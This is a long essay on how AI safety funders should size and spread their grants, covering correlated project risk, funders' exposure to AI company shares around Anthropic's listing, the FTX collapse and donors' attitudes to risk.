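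In Times Higher Education's *Concentrate cash, dilute impact, scientists warn*, the science policy lecturer Kieron Flanagan called the findings "plausible" but the definition of impact "narrow". He also suspected that elite researchers, who have the most say in funding decisions, favour concentration partly out of self-interest.

Other studies mostly support this. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) screened 3,567 articles and reviewed 92, including 24 with data on grant size and performance. Most of these 24 found that returns stop rising or diminish above some threshold, which varied by field and country. Some studies of large centres of excellence, however, did find benefits from concentration. The literature focuses heavily on North America and medicine, and 28 of the 92 articles were opinion or commentary.

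How much of this applies to AI safety depends on the size of the grant. The Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork. The professors who got them already had university posts, so most of their fixed costs were covered. Even so, there may be a minimum useful grant, since extra money seemed to make no difference below about $16,000–$25,000 a year, though the sample was too small to be sure. A new AI safety organisation has to pay for everything itself, so its minimum is surely higher, but we can't estimate it from a study of professors.

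*Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, a study of centres of excellence, describes earlier findings that research groups need about five to eight members, with no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient. The usual arguments for much larger groups are shared equipment and contact between people. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* lists telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers among the things small grants can't buy, and adds that small groups often lack the critical mass for transformative work. The obvious parallel in AI safety is large-scale computing, though a three-person policy group has much less need of it.

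### Does a funder's attention run out?

Venture capitalists have limited time to advise the companies they back. *The Optimal Portfolio of Start-up Firms in Venture Capital Finance* (Kanniainen and Keuschnigg, working paper 2000, journal article 2003) models the trade-off between the number of companies and the advice each one gets. Each start-up either succeeds and pays a fixed sum or fails and pays nothing. Advice raises a company's chance of survival, but each extra hour helps less than the last, which is a reason to spread the hours over more companies. Each extra hour is also a greater strain on the adviser, so a larger portfolio means less advice for each company and a lower chance that each survives. Founders facing worse odds need a bigger share of the profits to keep working hard, which reduces the investor's share. Beyond a certain portfolio size, adding another company is no longer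 worthwhile for the investor.

The result depends on both assumptions about effort. If each hour of advice helped as much as the last, the investor should back a single company. If extra effort never became harder, the model wouldn't determine a portfolio size. Kanniainen and Keuschnigg explained why investors typically finance fewer than ten start-ups, but they built the model to fit that fact, so the fact can't also count as a test of the model.

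Fulghieri and Sevilir (2009) argue in *Size and Focus of a Venture Capitalist's Portfolio* that an investor with several similar start-ups can move its time and money to another if one fails. With a smaller portfolio, the investor can give founders more help, which makes their own effort more worthwhile. In their model, the investor should keep the portfolio small when the start-ups have high potential, and expand it only when prospects are moderate and the companies are closely related.

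The two models disagree about how the size of potential successes should affect the size of the portfolio, which is the point that matters most to a hits-based funder. In Kanniainen and Keuschnigg's model, a larger return from success makes it worth backing more companies, because the adviser's effort on each one earns more. In Fulghieri and Sevilir's, higher potential makes undivided help more valuable, so the portfolio is smaller. Theory alone therefore doesn't show whether a funder who hopes for enormous successes should concentrate on a few projects.

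There is a little evidence on what investors do in practice. Bartkus, Kabir Hassan and Ngene (2013), in *Does venture capital portfolio size matter?*, found that venture capitalists take on too many companies, that success rates fall beyond some portfolio size, and that portfolios grow in the years after more money comes in. The last finding should worry AI safety funders in 2026. But a falling success rate alone doesn't show that a portfolio is too big. Thirty projects with a 10% success rate produce three successes on average, one more than ten projects with a 20% rate.

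These models apply best to funders who stay closely involved. Grantmakers take no share of the profits, so the step about founders demanding a bigger share doesn't apply to them, but their time is still limited. A foundation that sends money and waits for a report gives little advice that more projects could dilute. It still has to assess each proposal, though, which takes up most of the time for most grantmakers.

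### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

In 2023, soon after he started Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn made the best-known argument for spreading AI safety money across new teams. He acknowledged that having just founded an organisation was likely to bias him.

He first argued that far more people could do useful safety work than existing organisations could hire, judging from Apollo's own applicants and from strong candidates whom other organisations and training programmes had turned away. He guessed, without a solid method, that there were twice as many capable people as places if he counted only those who could contribute within a month, and 20 times as many if he included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

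Next, he claimed that existing organisations couldn't grow fast enough to absorb these people. He assumed that 100–500 people worked full-time on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and he wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years. He thought a handful of established groups might take four years to grow that much. He didn't see independent research as a substitute, because few people with families or established careers would accept the insecurity.

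His third premise was that little is lost when an organisation fails, because most of its staff would otherwise have contributed nothing to safety and they can take their new skills elsewhere. Finally, he thought it hard to predict who would do the most important work, so even if a few people account for most of the value, a funder should back many. He proposed a starter package of $100,000–$300,000 a person for groups of up to five, enough for about a year. At those rates the five to eight people in a viable research group would cost between $0.5m and $2.4m a year.

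Critics replied that the real shortage was of people who could lead research and train others. Hobbhahn answered that leadership can be learned. He knew many people who had never led a research programme but could run one for three to ten staff, and new groups could start by repeating or extending existing work. That's plausible, but it makes failure more harmful than his third premise suggests, because beginners' mistakes also waste other people's time.

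Another objection is that every new organisation needs its own director, payroll and accounts. If five teams of five each employ one person for operations, five people do no research, whereas a single organisation of 25 might need only two or three people for operations. Hobbhahn had feared that he would struggle to hire operations staff, but he didn't. He also pointed out that established charities can host a new team and handle its money. One reader who used to favour expanding existing organisations changed their mind after talking to staff at several of them and learning that growth was much harder than it looked. Duplicated overheads may be a smaller burden than the meetings and management layers of a fast-growing organisation.

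The objection about talent is harder to answer. Hobbhahn argued that new organisations can't trap good people, because the big AI laboratories can hire them away with more money and status. But this doesn't account for the value of the work they would have done elsewhere. If two researchers leave a strong team to found a weak one, the field loses whatever they would have done in those years. His third premise holds for people whom nobody else would hire, but not for the experienced founders a cautious funder prefers.

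The biggest change since 2023 concerns Hobbhahn's first premise. In 2026 Coefficient Giving reported more promising projects than people to work on them, almost the reverse of what he saw. Both could be right if junior researchers are plentiful and experienced ones scarce. In that case, more money for new teams will help only if founders come from outside the field's existing organisations. Coefficient seems to agree, since it thinks many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects.

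### One grant of $160 million, or many of $50,000

In July 2026, two funders made almost opposite choices. The new platform grantmaking.ai was choosing recipients for a $1m round that capped each grant at $50,000. Coefficient Giving announced the largest AI safety grant it had ever made, 3,200 times that cap, for an organisation about a month old.

The large grant went to Resolution, whose main figure is Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. He and other researchers from the institute joined the team of Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. They want theoretical reasons to trust an AI system before anyone builds it, and they plan to automate much of the research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108m and a further $52m that depends on successful hiring and the need for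 computing power. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient is the only funder for now.

Resolution gives several reasons for building one big organisation. Progress in one area can fill a gap in another, for instance when a theory of how models learn shows whether a proposed training method could work in practice. Researchers in separate organisations might exchange ideas only every six months, which allows very few exchanges if superintelligence is only a few years away. AI companies may also refuse to share their most advanced models with groups that lack expensive security, and one big organisation can spread that cost over many projects.

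The organisation is itself partly a portfolio. It hopes to have 40–80 staff within two years, working under a handful of research directors who each control their own area's direction, culture and hiring. Its founders admit that all of their research bets could fail. Irving's former team ran the Alignment Project, which funded 60 projects in its first round, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. People who had just run a programme of small and medium grants then chose to build a large organisation. This is some evidence in favour of large grants, though founders of a large organisation have an obvious interest in them.

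They acknowledge that experienced researchers who could found new teams are scarce, and that Resolution may make the shortage worse by hiring them. They see this as the main drawback. Resolution doesn't plan to take on people who need much training, so it won't do much for the junior researchers Hobbhahn wanted to employ. The base grant includes a small budget for supporting research elsewhere.

*We're building grantmaking.ai*, the launch post by the platform's founders, describes a different gap: many small projects and independent researchers fall below the large funders' threshold or outside their networks. The founders argue that a large institution can't assess a $30,000 proposal cheaply, even though the money might pay for a few months' work or for computing. At Hobbhahn's rates, $50,000 would support one person for two to six months, which is enough to test a person or an idea but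 not to build a team.

Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, is paying for the round. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* lists three reviewers: Gavin Leech, co-founder of the research firm Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and donor. The priority deadline was 13 July, and they aimed to decide by 28 July. Applicants didn't need a legal entity, most of each application was public, and recipients had to post quarterly progress reports. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the round also sets aside $100,000 for the best commenters on the site to give away. That leaves $900,000 for the reviewers, enough for between 18 and 180 grants. If the round went well, the founders hoped to distribute about $1m a month.

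Differences in the burden of assessing grants explain part of the contrast. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. At one working day per grant, 3,200 grants would occupy one person for about 14 years. For a funder with so much money and so few staff, each extra grant uses scarce staff time whatever its size, so large grants work best. Three reviewers with less than $1m to give away don't have this problem, and their quick public process limits the time each grant takes.

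But staff time alone can't justify $160m. Suppose assessing and setting up an organisation like Resolution costs $10m, a generous estimate. If equally good alternatives existed, the formula for the best grant would give $160m only with an exponent of about 0.94, meaning that doubling the working money nearly doubles the value. Fortin and Currie's estimates are mostly well below that, though they come from much smaller grants. So Coefficient must believe either that returns fall very slowly, because research areas strengthen one another and automated research can absorb a lot of computing, or that Resolution is far better than the next organisation. It must also believe that the people Resolution hires will do more there than in the jobs they leave. Because $52m is conditional on hiring and computing needs, Coefficient would lose less if returns fell faster than expected.

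grantmaking.ai's choice is right only if large funders are passing over small projects because assessing them takes too much work, rather than because the projects are weak. A few months of one person's time must also be enough to produce something useful, or at least to show who deserves more funding. And reviewers must be able to tell good proposals from bad ones quickly, or the 100th grant will be much worse than the first.

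Coefficient's beliefs and grantmaking.ai's are compatible. Coefficient's weakest claim is that a new organisation can use its last $50m as well as several smaller teams could, and no research on grant size comes close to testing it. Grantmaking.ai's weakest claim is that the projects other funders have missed are good, which is much cheaper to test.

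## What happens when projects, or their funders, fail together?

Fifty small grants can amount to one large bet if every team relies on the same idea about AI, because the teams will then mostly succeed or fail together. Funders can fail together too, since many of the people who pay for AI safety own shares in AI companies.

### Why 100 projects can spread risk like five

The correlation between two projects, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

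Suppose a funder makes n equal grants, each outcome has variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and every pair of projects has the same correlation. The variance of the total is nσ² for the projects themselves plus n(n − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. To get the variance of the average, divide by n²:

Var(average) = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent projects this is just σ²/n. So n correlated projects have the same spread as a smaller number of independent ones:

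Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 projects and a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the effective number of independent projects is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. Adding another 900 would barely raise it, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

| Correlation | 10 projects | 100 projects | 1,000 projects | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
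| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The formula works only when the variance is finite, so it doesn't apply to the value of projects under the heaviest-tailed power laws. It does apply to the number of hits, which has a finite variance because each project either is a hit or isn't.

A single shared cause is often easier to picture than a correlation. Suppose 50 projects use the same approach, which has a 50% chance of being workable. If it works, each project has an 8% chance of a hit, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each project still has a 4% chance overall, and the funder still expects two hits on average. But the chance of no hit at all is

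0.5 + 0.5 × 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 51%

If 50 independent projects each have a 4% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 13%. With 500 projects on the shared approach, that chance would still be 50%, because adding teams doesn't help if the approach doesn't work.

The correlation between any two of these 50 projects is only about 0.04. A funder who compared them in pairs would hardly notice a correlation that small, but it makes it four times as likely that all 50 will fail.

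If the funder divides the 50 projects between two equally promising and unrelated approaches, the chance of no hit falls to 32%. With five such approaches it falls to 19%, which is not far above the figure for full independence.

Correlation also helps the funder use early results to judge the remaining projects. One hit among the first ten would show that the approach works and double the remaining projects' chances to 8%, while ten misses would cut them to about 2.4%.

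### What AI safety projects have in common

Nobody has measured the correlation between AI safety projects, and it would be hard to do with so few hits to count. But we can name some events that would damage many projects at once.

One reason projects fail together is that they rely on the same technical assumption. Suppose 20 teams build tools that catch sabotage by reading a model's written reasoning. They may have different staff, software and funders, but if future models reason in a form that people can't read, all 20 tools become useless. Similarly, methods that need full access to a model's internals all depend on developers granting it.

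Shared training is a less obvious reason for projects to fail together. Many young researchers enter the field through a few programmes such as MATS, where they share mentors and learn which problems are worth working on. If the mentors are wrong about that, their former students may found a dozen organisations that repeat the mistake. Reviewers may not catch it, since they often come from the same circles. The head of MATS, for example, was one of the three reviewers for grantmaking.ai's $1m round.

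Projects also depend on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. A funder who expects it in 2027 will favour work that produces results within months, while one who expects it in 2035 can fund the training of students. These forecasts can change together. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #194*, recounts that many people brought their forecasts forward in November 2026 after METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reported on how fast AI was accelerating AI research. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline is now an intelligence explosion in 2027. thezvi takes that possibility seriously but thinks people have revised their forecasts too much, and tells readers to also prepare for a 2029 that looks mostly normal. If a hundred grantees rewrote their plans around the same report, they would all be exposed to the same mistake.

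In politics, one group's failure can directly harm the others. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that a handful of organisations with similar tactics dominate AI safety advocacy in Washington. New donors could therefore give heavily to these few groups, which might provoke a backlash, or hold off. He wants a portfolio of political approaches that can reach candidates across the political spectrum. That would help if one set of tactics fails, but it wouldn't protect against a scandal that discredits the whole subject. Leicht notes that heavy spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI.

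A dominant funder can also cause many projects to fail together. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that over half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budget from it. By then Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on digital sentience. Each decision may have been right, but projects with almost nothing else in common lost the same funder.

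Funders can check for shared risk by listing the few assumptions that matter most and adding up the money that depends on each. If one false assumption would waste 70% of a portfolio, splitting the money among many grants does not protect against that loss.

### Are uncorrelated bets worth the cost?

Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders who make their own judgements, partly because its own judgements may be wrong. An obvious objection is that if a funder already backs the most promising approach, money spent on other approaches probably has a lower expected value.

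In the example of the 50 projects, suppose the second approach has only a 30% chance of being workable, and the funder moves 25 projects to it. The expected number of hits falls from 2.0 to 1.6, while the chance of no hit falls from 51% to 41%. A risk-neutral funder who values every hit equally should not move them.

But hits on the same approach often overlap. Suppose only the first hit in each approach has value, because later ones repeat it. Putting all 50 projects on the better approach produces 0.49 useful hits on average, and the even split produces 0.70. The split would be better even if the second approach had only a 7% chance of being workable.

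Most research is somewhere between these two cases, so the argument about uncorrelated bets is largely about how much a second success adds. The reply is right when successes add up, as they might for teams that each help a different government, but it is much weaker when 30 teams are looking for the same discovery.

The value of a grant also depends on what other funders support. If they already fund 200 projects on the leading approach, 25 more may add very little, even if a donor with no other grants would consider them the best available. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal AI safety grant, because they are in areas it is badly placed to fund. If so, a new donor can find projects that are both better and less correlated with the rest of the field. But the estimate comes from a funder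 that wants donors to join it, and its own staff chose the projects, which may therefore share some of its assumptions.

An unusual approach is worth funding only if it has a plausible route to success. Without one, it adds nothing to the chance of a hit, however independent it is of the other projects.

### How much safety money depends on AI shares

Varied projects can still run out of money together if their funders' wealth depends on the same industry. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, SFF and the OpenAI Foundation account for about 70% of the AI safety money expected in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, whose money SFF distributes, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Coefficient also holds investments in AI companies, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, got rich from shares in Facebook,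 now Meta, which also develops AI.

Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, but he gives no figures. He wrote the questions in October for a strategy summit and published them in late November with comments from about five people who knew the field.

The next wave of donors will be even more exposed to a single company's share price. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued that pledge at $37.8 billion, based on the company's $380 billion valuation. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values it at $112 billion, based on the price of the November listing. The pledge covers all causes, and AI safety may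 get only a small part. Even so, a 10% change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $11 billion, or six times what the whole field expects to receive in 2026.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches share donations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The company has committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and may add 2% for each 50% rise in its value above a baseline. The fund would grow fastest in a boom, when other donors would also have the most to give.

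Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI developers increasingly depends on how much those developers are worth. An evaluator that finds a serious danger in a model could lower the price of the shares that fund its work. This conflict of interest would exist even if no donor ever put pressure on the evaluator.

### What the FTX collapse did to grantees

AI safety lost a major funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had started only that year but was already one of the larger funders in the field. Its staff resigned and warned that many of the grants they had promised would probably go unpaid.

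Some grantees had already hired people or left other jobs because of those promises. They then had to look for money from funders who hadn't planned for them, at the same time as everyone else in their position. Nobody knows how many careers this affected.

Grantees could also face demands to return a grant years later, even if they had spent it properly. FTX's administrators tried to recover payments for its creditors, and Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

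Some of what the Future Fund paid for survived. In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), which announces the hiring of a former FTX insider, Chen writes that the fund provided seed money for Manifold, his prediction-market company, and that the fund's approach inspired much of Manifund's work. He also writes that FTX's collapse harmed its customers, including him, and damaged the wider movement.

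An ordinary fall in share prices could affect future grants in much the same way as FTX's collapse, and it could shrink several large funders at once. But FTX was a fraud, and an ordinary fall wouldn't force charities to return old grants.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), which registers shares for public sale, with the American regulator on 26 October, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives an offer price of $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. It raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record, and a further $26 billion from a private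 sale to other technology companies.

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day. They were down as much as 10% before trading opened the next day, according to *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (Gulf News).

The listing gave donors a public price for their shares, but not much cash at first. Anthropic sold 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, and existing shareholders sold about 24 million, worth roughly $2 billion.

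Anthropic employees face unusually strict rules on selling their shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them can sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The regulator requires them to wait at least 30 days after making such a plan before they sell, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees. The co-founders, and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company, may have to wait up to 365 days to sell most of their holdings.

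These rules also limit donations. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to WFTV. A donor whose next sale is 60 days away can't respond to a crash this week.

The first-day allowance was still large by the standards of AI safety. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that insiders could sell up to 316 million shares that day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. But only about 6% of the company trades freely, according to Gulf News. Heavy selling could therefore push the price down, and donors who all wait for the same date may get less than they expect.

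### Should donors sell early?

The basic case for selling Anthropic shares is that it is risky to keep money that hundreds of projects will need in one company. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 American shares since 1926 and found that most returned less over their lifetime than short-term government debt. Anthropic may be an exception, but it has committed about $895 billion to buying or leasing computing power and other infrastructure. That is roughly 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so a fall in demand could hurt it badly.

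Chen first asks how likely a crash is, in which the leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, generally optimistic about these companies, thought the chance was "not that low". The commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's own model, but would have guessed higher. These are guesses, but even a 10% chance is high for a field whose largest funders may all be exposed to a crash.

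The comments also include a counterargument in favor of holding AI shares, a strategy that some donors call mission hedging. If AI companies thrive, the danger is closer, so the shares would provide money when it is most useful for AI safety. If the companies crash, powerful AI is probably further away, so money for AI safety may be worth much less.

Suppose a donor holds $100 million in AI shares that have a 10% chance of losing 80% of their value in a crash. If the current price is fair, and ignoring interest, the shares will be worth about $109 million if there is no crash (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 109 ≈ 100). A donor who sells therefore gives up $9 million if there is no crash and has $80 million more if there is one. On average these cancel out, so selling does more good only if a dollar does more good after a crash than it would without one, which is where the two sides disagree.

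A dollar might well do more good after a crash, because other funders would also be poorer and good projects would go unfunded. If total value rises with the square root of total funding, the last dollar does about 2.2 times as much good when the field has only a fifth as much money. Selling AI shares is then better than holding them, unless the crash also makes the work less than about 45% as important. But if the donor expects AI shares to return 10 percentage points more than cash, selling is worthwhile only if a dollar does at least 2.25 times as much good after a crash. On those assumptions, selling and holding are almost equally good.

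The counter-case supports only owning AI companies in general, not Anthropic in particular. In one of Chen's examples of a crash, the government shuts Anthropic down in favour of a rival. Anthropic could also lose its customers to a competitor. In either case AI would keep advancing, the danger would be as great as before, and donors with only Anthropic shares would have lost most of their money. A donor who believes in mission hedging should still exchange some of those shares for a range of AI investments. This would give only partial protection, since chip makers and other AI stocks also fell on the day after the listing.

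It is harder to decide how much to move out of AI altogether. The first few billion dollars moved would be the most valuable, since without them very little might survive a crash. Each further billion would matter less, so even someone who thinks the counter-case is mostly right could reasonably sell a substantial part and keep the rest.

Donors also have a reason to give early. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reasoned in December 2025 that if a lot of money was about to reach the charities he cared about, his own donations would do more good before it arrived. This reasoning applies only to donors who can already sell, and only if good projects are short of money now.

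Donors who can't sell their shares yet can still avoid the Future Fund's mistake by promising only what they already have in cash, or by setting aside the full amount when they announce a grant. A promise to pay from next year's shares puts the risk of a crash on a five-person team, which is much less able to bear it than the donor.

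## How much failure should a funder accept?

Suppose one funder makes 20 safe grants that each help 100 people, while another makes 20 risky grants, of which 19 fail and one helps 3,000. The second funder fails 95% of the time but helps 1,000 more people than the first. A funder who cares only about the people helped should therefore judge a portfolio by how many it helps in total, not by its success rate.

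Most of us sensibly avoid big risks with our own money, because losing our savings would hurt more than doubling them would help. An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that donors are mistaken to think they should be just as cautious when they give. The second person a charity rescues gains as much as the first. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, similarly argues that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor doesn't feel ten times as pleased.

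### When one funder is most of the field

Research successes can overlap, so twice as many may not do twice as much good. Suppose the value of AI safety research rises with the square root of the number of useful results, and other funders will produce 100 of them. A small funder can add either one more result for certain or a 10% chance of ten more. The gamble is worth only about 2% less than the sure result, so the small funder can more or less ignore the risk.

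Now suppose the others will produce only ten results, and a large funder can add either ten for certain or a 10% chance of 100. The gamble is worth 44% less than the certain ten. The funder can avoid most of this loss by splitting its money. Ten independent projects, each with a 10% chance of ten results, are worth only 9% less than the certain ten, and 100 projects, each with a 10% chance of one result, are worth 1% less. So a large funder has good reason to back many projects even if it cares only about the total good.

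Coefficient Giving is in this position. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, made $60 million in AI safety grants in 2025, less than a fifth of Coefficient's total.

Small donors can't ignore risk altogether. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* and *Against much financial risk tolerance* both make this point about investments, since a small donor's shares tend to fall along with everyone else's. Grants are similar. In the square-root example, one more result is worth nearly five times as much when the field has four results as when it has 100. A small donor therefore has little reason to fear failure itself, but should prefer a project that might succeed when most of the others have failed.

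### The wish to have made a difference

Many donors also want to know that their own money helped. Someone with $1,000 might be choosing between two charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no good. Splitting the money reduces the chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%, but it does less expected good if one charity is even slightly better.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that caution about one's own impact can conflict with wanting the world to be better. In a version of its main example, without the donor's help, ten people survive a disaster if a coin lands heads and none survive if it lands tails. Project A saves ten more people either way. Project B saves nobody on heads and 21 on tails.

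| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors if the donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Survivors with project A | 20 | 10 |
| Survivors with project B | 10 | 21 |

A donor who dislikes risk in their own contribution will choose A, because it always saves 10 people. But A gives an even chance of 10 or 20 survivors overall, while B gives an even chance of 10 or 21, so B is better for everyone except the donor. B stochastically dominates A, meaning it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given number of survivors, and a better chance for some numbers.

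The problem gets worse when several donors think this way. Suppose two funders can each back either a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or one of two risky projects. Exactly one of the risky projects will work, and it will save four lives. If both funders choose safe projects, they save four lives and do some harm. If each backs a different risky project, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm, though one of them will have wasted its money. Two funders who each insist that their own grant succeed will choose the safe projects and do harm they could have avoided.

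A dislike of unknown odds, which philosophers call ambiguity aversion, can mislead donors too. In another of Greaves and colleagues' examples, someone can build relationships with one or both of two political parties before an election that nobody can predict. Befriending both guarantees some influence whoever wins, but befriending only the party that would govern worse does more to make the country's future less uncertain.

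Not everyone accepts this. Buchak, in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, argues that aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity can each be a good reason to divide money among several charities. *Better difference-making views* describes ways to keep some concern for one's own impact without the bad results. One is to ignore which outcome goes with which side of the coin and compare best case with best case and worst with worst. In the disaster example, A then adds 10 in both cases, while B adds 10 in one and 11 in the other, so the donor picks B. This solves the problem but gives up much of what made the difference the donor's own.

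Greaves and colleagues find it odd to seek meaning through benevolence and then choose what is worse for the people one meant to help, though they don't claim that it is wrong to want a meaningful life. Someone giving away their own savings can reasonably accept doing a little less good in exchange for the satisfaction of having helped. A foundation's staff have a much weaker excuse, since the money isn't theirs.

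### Very small probabilities

A grant can look excellent only because someone has multiplied an enormous benefit by a tiny chance. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If the chance is actually one in a billion, the project saves one life in expectation, and nobody can reliably tell those two chances apart.

If 10,000 donors each turn down a separate project with a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, together they give up a 63% chance of preventing it. This counts against ignoring very small probabilities, as some people would. Greaves and colleagues add that the small probability is usually the chance that one donor makes the difference, while the chance of the catastrophe itself may be large.

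It is better to discount each estimate according to how unreliable it is, because a funder picks the projects with the highest estimates, and some of those are high only by mistake. If the errors are typically as large as the real differences between projects, then on the usual bell-curve assumptions only half of a project's apparent advantage over the average is real, on average. If the errors are three times as large, only a tenth is. A project whose large apparent advantage rests on a guess may therefore be a worse choice than one with a smaller but well-supported advantage.

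Most AI safety grants might have a 4% or 10% chance of producing a useful result. The estimated chance that the result will prevent a catastrophe is tiny. A funder comparing two projects that detect sabotage can mostly ignore this second estimate, because it is about equally uncertain for both. It matters much more when the funder compares AI safety with, say, malaria nets.

### Donors, founders and the field

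At a 4% hit rate, it takes 57 independent projects to have a 90% chance of at least one hit, and each project can have a different funder. Nearly all of these funders will see their project fail, but the field will probably get a hit, as long as they choose different projects. If all 57 back the same project, it will be well funded, but its chance of success will be little more than 4%.

Small donors can take this reasoning further with a donor lottery, in which people pool their gifts and one of them, chosen at random, decides where all the money goes. A donor with $1,000 might get a one-in-100 chance of directing $100,000. The expected amount is the same, but only the winner has to spend weeks studying the options. *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* recommends these lotteries because they make it practical for small donors to do the research that good grants require.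 A donor who hates having a 99% chance of directing nothing probably cares about more than the total good done.

Unlike funders, founders have only one project at a time. Someone who starts three projects in a career, each with a 4% chance of a hit, has an 88% chance of never having one. Tomasik argues that altruists can take riskier careers than other people, since only their expected impact should matter. That makes sense for impact, but a founder whose project fails also personally loses income and perhaps professional standing. Founders who accept as much risk as a funder, without a portfolio to spread it across, may therefore regret it.

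Funders can't fully insure founders against failure, because someone who gets the same reward whether the project succeeds or fails has less reason to work hard. Investors deal with this by leaving founders a large share of the company, which a charity can't do. A grantmaker can still take on part of the risk, for example by paying for a few months of notice if the project closes, or by being willing to fund the same person again after an honest failure. This costs little and may attract people with families or good jobs who would otherwise stay away.

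### Unlucky bets and mistakes

A failure rate alone doesn't show whether a funder is doing well. If a funder makes grants of equal size and 90% achieve nothing, the portfolio returns 50 cents per dollar when each success is worth five times its cost, and $5 per dollar when each is worth 50 times its cost. If a share f of the grants fails completely, the funder breaks even when each success is worth 1 / (1 − f) times its cost, which is ten times at a 90% failure rate and 100 times at 99%. A funder with almost no failures may be avoiding the projects with the largest possible benefits.

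Lewars, the adviser to large donors, separates failures from mistakes. Lewars sees nothing wrong if a donor expects 65% of grants to fail and 65% do. But if 65% look like mistakes in hindsight, for instance because the grants did more harm than good or the founder turned out to be a fraud, he says the donor needs to learn from them. He wants donors to define both terms before they start.

Suppose a funder gives $100,000 to the three engineers who want to monitor AI agents for signs of sabotage. It writes down an 80% chance of a working prototype within six months, a 10% chance that an AI company adopts it, and the main risk, which is that companies won't share the data the tool needs. If the prototype works but the companies refuse, the project failed because of a risk the funder understood when it made the grant. But if the engineers never produce a prototype because two of them had other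 full-time jobs, and the funder didn't ask about this, the funder made a mistake. Without a written forecast, it would be easy to call either outcome bad luck. The forecast can also help the funder recognize a lucky success, such as when the tool finds a buyer for reasons the funder never considered.

A funder needs to see many projects fail before it can conclude that its 10% forecasts were wrong. If it forecasts a 10% chance of success for each of 50 independent projects, it should expect five successes, and would see none only about once in 200 tries. If it does see none, its forecasts were probably too optimistic, or the projects shared a weakness it hadn't noticed. A grantmaker could try to avoid blame for failures by giving every project a 1% chance, but five successes in 50 would then show that its forecasts were probably too pessimistic. Forecasts about the next six months are especially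 useful because the funder soon learns how they turned out.

Coefficient Giving's staff forecast the odds of success and track the results. The disappointments it lists include advocacy for pandemic preparedness, which it funded after COVID-19. The advocacy had early momentum, but governments never authorised most of the proposed spending. Funding it may have been a good bet that lost, or Coefficient Giving may have misread the politics, and it's impossible to tell which from the outcome alone.

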